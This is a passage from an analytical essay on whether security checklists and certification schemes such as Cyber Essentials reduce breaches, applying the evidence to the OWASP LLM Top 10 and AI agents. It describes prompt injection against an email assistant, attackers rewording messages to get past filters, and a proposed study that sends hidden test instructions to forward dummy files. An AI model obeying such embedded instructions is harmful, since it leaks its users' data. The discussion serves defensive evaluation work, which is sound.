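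| Password changes | The measure did little good | Other rules kept it after NIST dropped it | Some auditors went on asking for it |

The recommended measure itself was the main problem only in the password case. The web Top 10 was too vague to test against, but the risks it listed were real. Most of the other trouble came from how people cited a text or checked compliance with it. So even if OWASP's volunteers write an excellent AI list, it could still work poorly as a rule.

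How quickly problems were fixed depended largely on who controlled the rule. The defence department stopped an unwanted change with one order, and the payment council moved its SSL deadline with one bulletin. Nobody controlled the password rule, which had spread into payment contracts, government requirements, customers' questionnaires and company policies, so each owner had to decide separately to change it. If a dozen regulators and several thousand corporate buyers copy the LLM Top 10 into their own documents, OWASP will not be able to correct those copies by publishing a new edition.

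### How far the comparison with AI lists holds

The LLM Top 10 mixes different kinds of problem, the same weakness Curphey found in the web list. Prompt injection is an attack, excessive agency is a design fault, and sensitive information disclosure is a result. An auditor who had to test all ten would probably do as MasterCard did, testing the few that a scanner can handle and taking the company's word for the rest. Poisoned memory that takes effect weeks later would likely be among the first items dropped, because testing for it is harder to automate than typing attacks into a chatbot.

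Old advice could also persist, as it did with passwords. If customers copied the 2025 LLM Top 10's emphasis on the system prompt into their security questionnaires, a company may still be answering questions about its system prompt in 2030, even though the 2026 edition prioritizes limiting what the model can do. This would be less harmful than forced password changes, because a careful system prompt does some good, but it would take time the company could have spent on the assistant's permissions.

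The patch problem would be worse for AI. A supplier of encryption software decides when to release a new version, and an agency decides when to install it. The company with the email assistant may have neither choice, because its supplier can update or withdraw the model behind the assistant. A certificate tied to one model could then lapse even if the company changed nothing. If the company could choose, it might keep the old model to preserve the certificate, even if the new one resisted injection much better. A certificate for the limits around the model would last longer, because those limits stay the same when the model changes.

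Timing is another difference. The transition between FIPS standards took seven years, long enough for OWASP to publish four or five new editions of the LLM Top 10 at its average pace so far. A regulator that moved as slowly as NIST could not keep up by adopting each edition in turn, so it would have to skip some or write requirements that do not depend on the edition.

The comparison is weakest where the older rules had a known remedy. Parameterised queries stop SQL injection, and newer versions of TLS replaced SSL. The payment council could set a deadline because businesses had a replacement to adopt, even if some needed longer than expected. Prompt injection has no such remedy, so a regulator could not sensibly order companies to eliminate it by June 2028. It could set a deadline for removing tools that an assistant does not need, or for placing a check in ordinary code before each risky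 action, because companies can finish those changes.

There is also less evidence about individual measures for AI. Researchers had studied regular password changes for years before NIST changed its advice on them, but there is no comparable research on human approval of an AI agent's actions. A regulator that made human approval compulsory now could be requiring something that works well, or entrenching a measure that is later advised against, as 90-day password changes were. It could limit the damage from a wrong guess by giving each measure a review date and telling auditors not to fail a company for dropping a measure that the current edition advises against.

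## Whether following a checklist reduces breaches

Even an incomplete, outdated and unevenly audited checklist can prevent breaches if the companies that follow it would otherwise have done less. The best-studied example is Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme that the UK government launched in June 2014. It has five controls: firewalls, secure configuration (such as changing default passwords), user access control, malware protection and prompt security updates. A company earns the basic certificate through a self-assessment. For the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of its systems.

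The scheme is designed to counter unsophisticated attacks over the internet. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which runs the scheme with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), compares such an attack to "a thief trying your front door to see if it's unlocked".

### Known flaws and real breaches

Such, Ciholas and colleagues tested the five controls on paper in *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, a study sponsored by the UK government. They randomly selected 200 of the 10,488 flaws recorded in a public database over two years, then examined the systems of four small and medium-sized companies in finance, scientific services, web development and hospitality. Of the flaws selected, 137 affected at least one company. Two researchers independently judged whether the controls would have dealt with each of these.

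The controls fully mitigated 95 of the 137 flaws (69.3%), partly mitigated 40 (29.2%) and did not mitigate two. For 38 of the 40, the company would have had to wait for a supplier to release a patch. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) nevertheless says the controls mitigate 99% of such flaws, citing an earlier report by the same team. That percentage seems to include the partly mitigated flaws, since 135 of 137 is 98.5%.

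A simulation like this shows what the controls can do under good conditions. Such and colleagues assumed the companies would implement the controls almost perfectly, and left out phishing, insiders and targeted attacks. They also counted every flaw once, although criminals exploit some constantly and others never.

Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls*, worked from reports of real breaches instead. A security company gave them reports on 50 incidents, 45 of which had enough detail to use. For each of the 45, they drew a fault tree, a diagram of the events that led to the breach, and marked where a control could have broken the chain. In the first phase of the attack, usually the break-in, the five controls alone would have been enough in 17 cases. The other 28 also needed measures outside the scheme, such as staff training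 or log monitoring. When the researchers looked only at the earliest steps of that phase, the five controls would have been enough in 25 cases.

Badva and colleagues also ask whether the scheme should include backups, which help a company recover from an attack but don't prevent one. A member of Parliament was still asking for backups to be included in April 2026, according to a minister's written answer, *Cybersecurity* (Narayan, 2026).

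The two studies differ on which control matters most. Installing updates helped most often in the first study, but it was relevant to only 19 of the 45 breaches in the second, where firewalls and secure configuration were each relevant to 39. The difference probably comes from what the researchers sampled. The first study used a database of software flaws, many of which a patch can fix, whereas many of the real breaches in the second began with a phishing email. An AI checklist could likewise look more or less effective depending on whether researchers compared it with published attack messages or losses at real companies.

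Fault trees can't show how often the controls work, because the security company's reports covered only successful attacks. The trees also can't show whether an attacker blocked by a firewall would have found another way in.

### Insurance claims and careful companies

The most quoted evidence for Cyber Essentials comes from insurance claims. According to DSIT's evaluation, certified organisations made 80% fewer claims in 2022 than uncertified ones with the same policy. NCSC gives a later figure of 92%, which it attributes to the provider of the free insurance that comes with certification. The cybersecurity minister, Feryal Clark, cited the 92% figure in an October 2024 speech, saying that ministers had always believed the scheme worked and "we can now prove that it does".

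The figure does not prove this, because organisations choose whether to apply. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations held a certificate that year, fewer than 1%. Those that apply may already have been more careful, which would make the certificate look effective even if it did nothing.

Suppose 1,000 careful companies and 1,000 careless ones have yearly claim rates of 1% and 12%. Suppose also that getting a certificate doesn't change any company's chance of making a claim, but most of the careful companies get one.

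| Group | Careful companies | Careless companies | Claims in a year | Claim rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 900 | 100 | 21 | 2.1% |
| Not certified | 100 | 900 | 109 | 10.9% |

The certified companies make 81% fewer claims, although certification has prevented none.

However, selection would have to be very strong to explain the whole difference. Even if every certified company were careful and every other company careless, a 92% gap would require the careless ones to be 12.5 times as likely to claim. Many organisations also apply for reasons that have little to do with caution. In DSIT's survey, 35% of current and former certificate holders said they had first applied mainly because government contracts required it. Certification therefore probably does reduce claims, but the claims data cannot show by how much.

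Claims are also an imperfect measure of breaches. A company that received the free policy, which pays up to £25,000, with its certificate may be less likely to claim than one that sought insurance. Counting reported attacks could instead make certification seem to attract attacks, because certified organisations may simply notice more of them. DSIT cites research by Britain Thinks in which 50% of certificate holders said that someone had targeted them in the past year, compared with 24% of organisations that had never held a certificate.

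DSIT's evaluation did not measure successful attacks, so it did not establish whether following the checklist reduces breaches. DSIT explains that attacks may be infrequent and that victims may not disclose them. Its contractor instead surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate, without matching the two groups in detail. Of the certificate holders, 82% were confident that the controls had improved their protection. But when asked how far they would have adopted each control without the scheme, they gave average scores between 8.4 and 9.2 out of 10.

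If those answers are accurate, certification changed little. DSIT suspects some organisations overestimated what they would have done without certification, and one interview supports this. A large company said Cyber Essentials had drawn its attention to 500 or 600 machines nearing the end of support, which nobody would otherwise have been watching.

The government knows which organisations hold certificates but has no data on whether they reported an incident, as a technology minister acknowledged in December 2025 (Narayan, 2025, in *Cybercrime*). Linking certificate records to incident reports may be feasible, and would at least let researchers compare organisations of similar size and type.

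The wealth manager St. James's Place began requiring Cyber Essentials Plus across its network of partner firms in 2023. Its head of cyber security reports about 80% fewer incidents since then, according to Government Technology's *Ten years of Cyber Essentials*. Because careless partners had to comply along with careful ones, this figure avoids much of the selection problem and is in some ways better evidence than the insurance figure. But without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the fall came from other changes over the same period.

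### Problems that remain under perfect compliance

In *Compliance Cautions* (2020), Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues looked for security problems that could remain at an organisation that followed a standard exactly. Six researchers divided up three US standards, which cover federal tax information, payment cards and the electric grid, and examined them line by line. They found 148 issues that could leave a fully compliant organisation insecure. They rated three as extremely high risk, 25 as high, 60 as moderate and 60 as low, based on likelihood and severity.

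Four experts who worked with the standards then checked 49 of the issues. They "confirmed" an issue if they had seen it in practice, and called it "plausible" if they had not but thought it could occur elsewhere.

| Standard | Issues found | High or extremely high risk | Checked | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax information (IRS Publication 1075) | 81 | 15 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
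| Payment cards (PCI DSS 3.2) | 46 | 8 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Electric grid (NERC CIP 007-6) | 21 | 5 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 148 | 28 | 49 | 36 | 10 | 3 |

The experts checked 25 of the 28 most serious issues but only 24 of the other 120, so their high rate of agreement may not hold for the rest. They confirmed only one of the nine grid issues. The expert on the grid standard, who had helped write many of the grid rules, explained that related documents fill some of its gaps.

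Some of the issues are omissions. The tax standard did not require technicians to check that a backup was clean before restoring it, so they could reinstall an attacker's software along with the data. Other issues are harmful requirements. The same standard required regular password changes, a worse practice than an organisation might have chosen itself. The payment standard required extra audit checks for companies that monitored their wireless networks automatically, so a company could avoid those checks by not using automated monitoring.

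Compliance also takes staff time. New York City's compliance team, with several technicians, spent about four months preparing for one tax-data audit. That time is well spent only if the audit improves security more than the same people could have in four months of other work.

This kind of expert review can find weaknesses in a standard, but it can't show that organisations would be safer without one. The researchers did not compare compliant organisations with others or count breaches. They also assumed that organisations would do nothing beyond the text. New York City, however, had a board that reviewed every proposed change to its systems, and those reviews reduced several of the risks. A later study, *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022), examined how organisations add such measures to fill the gaps in compliance programmes.

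### Compliance and breaches in hospitals

US hospitals provide evidence on actual breaches. Under a federal programme to encourage electronic health records, hospitals attested that they met "meaningful use" standards, which included protecting patients' data. *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2018) matched hospitals that had attested with similar ones that had not, then compared how the number of breaches changed in each group. This accounts for differences between the groups that stay constant, such as a long-standing habit of caution, but not for those that arise around the time of attestation, for example if a hospital attests just after hiring a better security team.

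Hospitals that attested had fewer breaches by outsiders at first, but no further improvement the following year. Accidental breaches by their own staff rose in the short term and later fell. Kwon and Johnson found no link between attestation and malicious breaches by insiders. A study that lasted only a year, or that added all breaches together, would have missed most of this pattern. The programme also promoted new record systems, which may have caused some of the early accidents, so the results do not isolate the effect of the security requirements.

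An earlier study suggests that the benefit depends on how good an organisation's security already is. Kwon and Johnson (2013), in *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance*, studied 243 hospitals and found that in operationally mature ones, compliance "does not affect actual security", but breaches reduced compliance. A simple comparison of these mature hospitals would therefore show fewer breaches at the compliant ones, even though compliance had not prevented any. Kwon and Johnson measured perceived compliance, so the result may partly reflect how managers felt about their hospitals after a breach.

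### Whether the benefit carries over to AI

Basic controls work well when attackers repeat the same attack. A criminal with a publicly available tool may try one flaw on thousands of companies, and patching that flaw stops every attempt that depends on it. Prompt injections are much easier to vary, and adaptive attackers in experiments got past most published defences by varying them.

The value of a filter depends on how many real attackers adapt. Suppose a filter stops 99% of hostile emails that reuse known wording and 10% of those with new wording. If 95% of the emails reuse known wording, the filter prevents about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. If only half do, it prevents about 55%. A company could thus benefit a good deal from a filter that fails badly in laboratory tests, but the benefit would shrink as attackers learned to reword their messages.

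The company with the email assistant could hold a Cyber Essentials certificate and still lose its merger files. Its firewall has to let email in, the newsletter contains no malware, the software is up to date, and the assistant uses the account of an employee who is allowed to read the files. The secure configuration control comes closest to helping, because it requires computers to provide only the services needed for their role.

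The advice on excessive agency in OWASP's lists follows this principle, and an attacker cannot get around a missing permission by rewording the attack. The record of Cyber Essentials therefore gives more reason to expect results from limiting an agent's powers than from trying to recognise hostile text. This evidence is still indirect, because the five controls protect computers and accounts and the studies did not involve AI agents.

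### What a study of an AI checklist would need to measure

A proper study would measure harm, such as files sent to outsiders and unauthorised actions, rather than certificates or managers' confidence. It would also need to record how many agents each company runs, what they can do and how much outside material they read. Otherwise a company that avoided harm by barely using AI would look like a success for the checklist. Researchers would have to verify which measures each company had in place and install the same logging everywhere, because companies following the checklist might otherwise report more attacks only because they detect more.

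The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) is a partial model for studying whether checklists reduce breaches. It follows the same medium and large businesses and high-income charities from year to year to link their security practices with later incidents. This makes it easier to tell whether a practice came before or after a breach, but the organisations still choose their own practices.

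Random assignment would solve that problem. A large buyer that planned to require an AI checklist of all its suppliers could phase in the requirement and choose by lot which suppliers went first. Those still waiting would be the comparison group.

The main difficulty in measuring a checklist's effect is that serious incidents are rare. NCC Group, a security company, notes that 43% of UK businesses reported a breach or attack in the latest official survey, but leaks through an AI agent must be far less common. If 2% of companies suffered such a leak each year and the checklist halved that rate, a study would need about 2,300 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

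Researchers could study fewer companies if they sent harmless test injections, with the companies' consent. For example, an email might contain a hidden instruction to forward a dummy file to the researchers. If 30% of AI assistants in the comparison group and 15% in the checklist group followed the instruction, about 120 companies in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The researchers would have to keep writing new test messages and still record real incidents.

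The study should test the checklist's main measures separately and together. One group of companies could add filters, another could restrict what its agents may do, and a third could do both. Researchers would also need to measure how much useful work the agents still completed, because switching the agents off would also prevent leaks.
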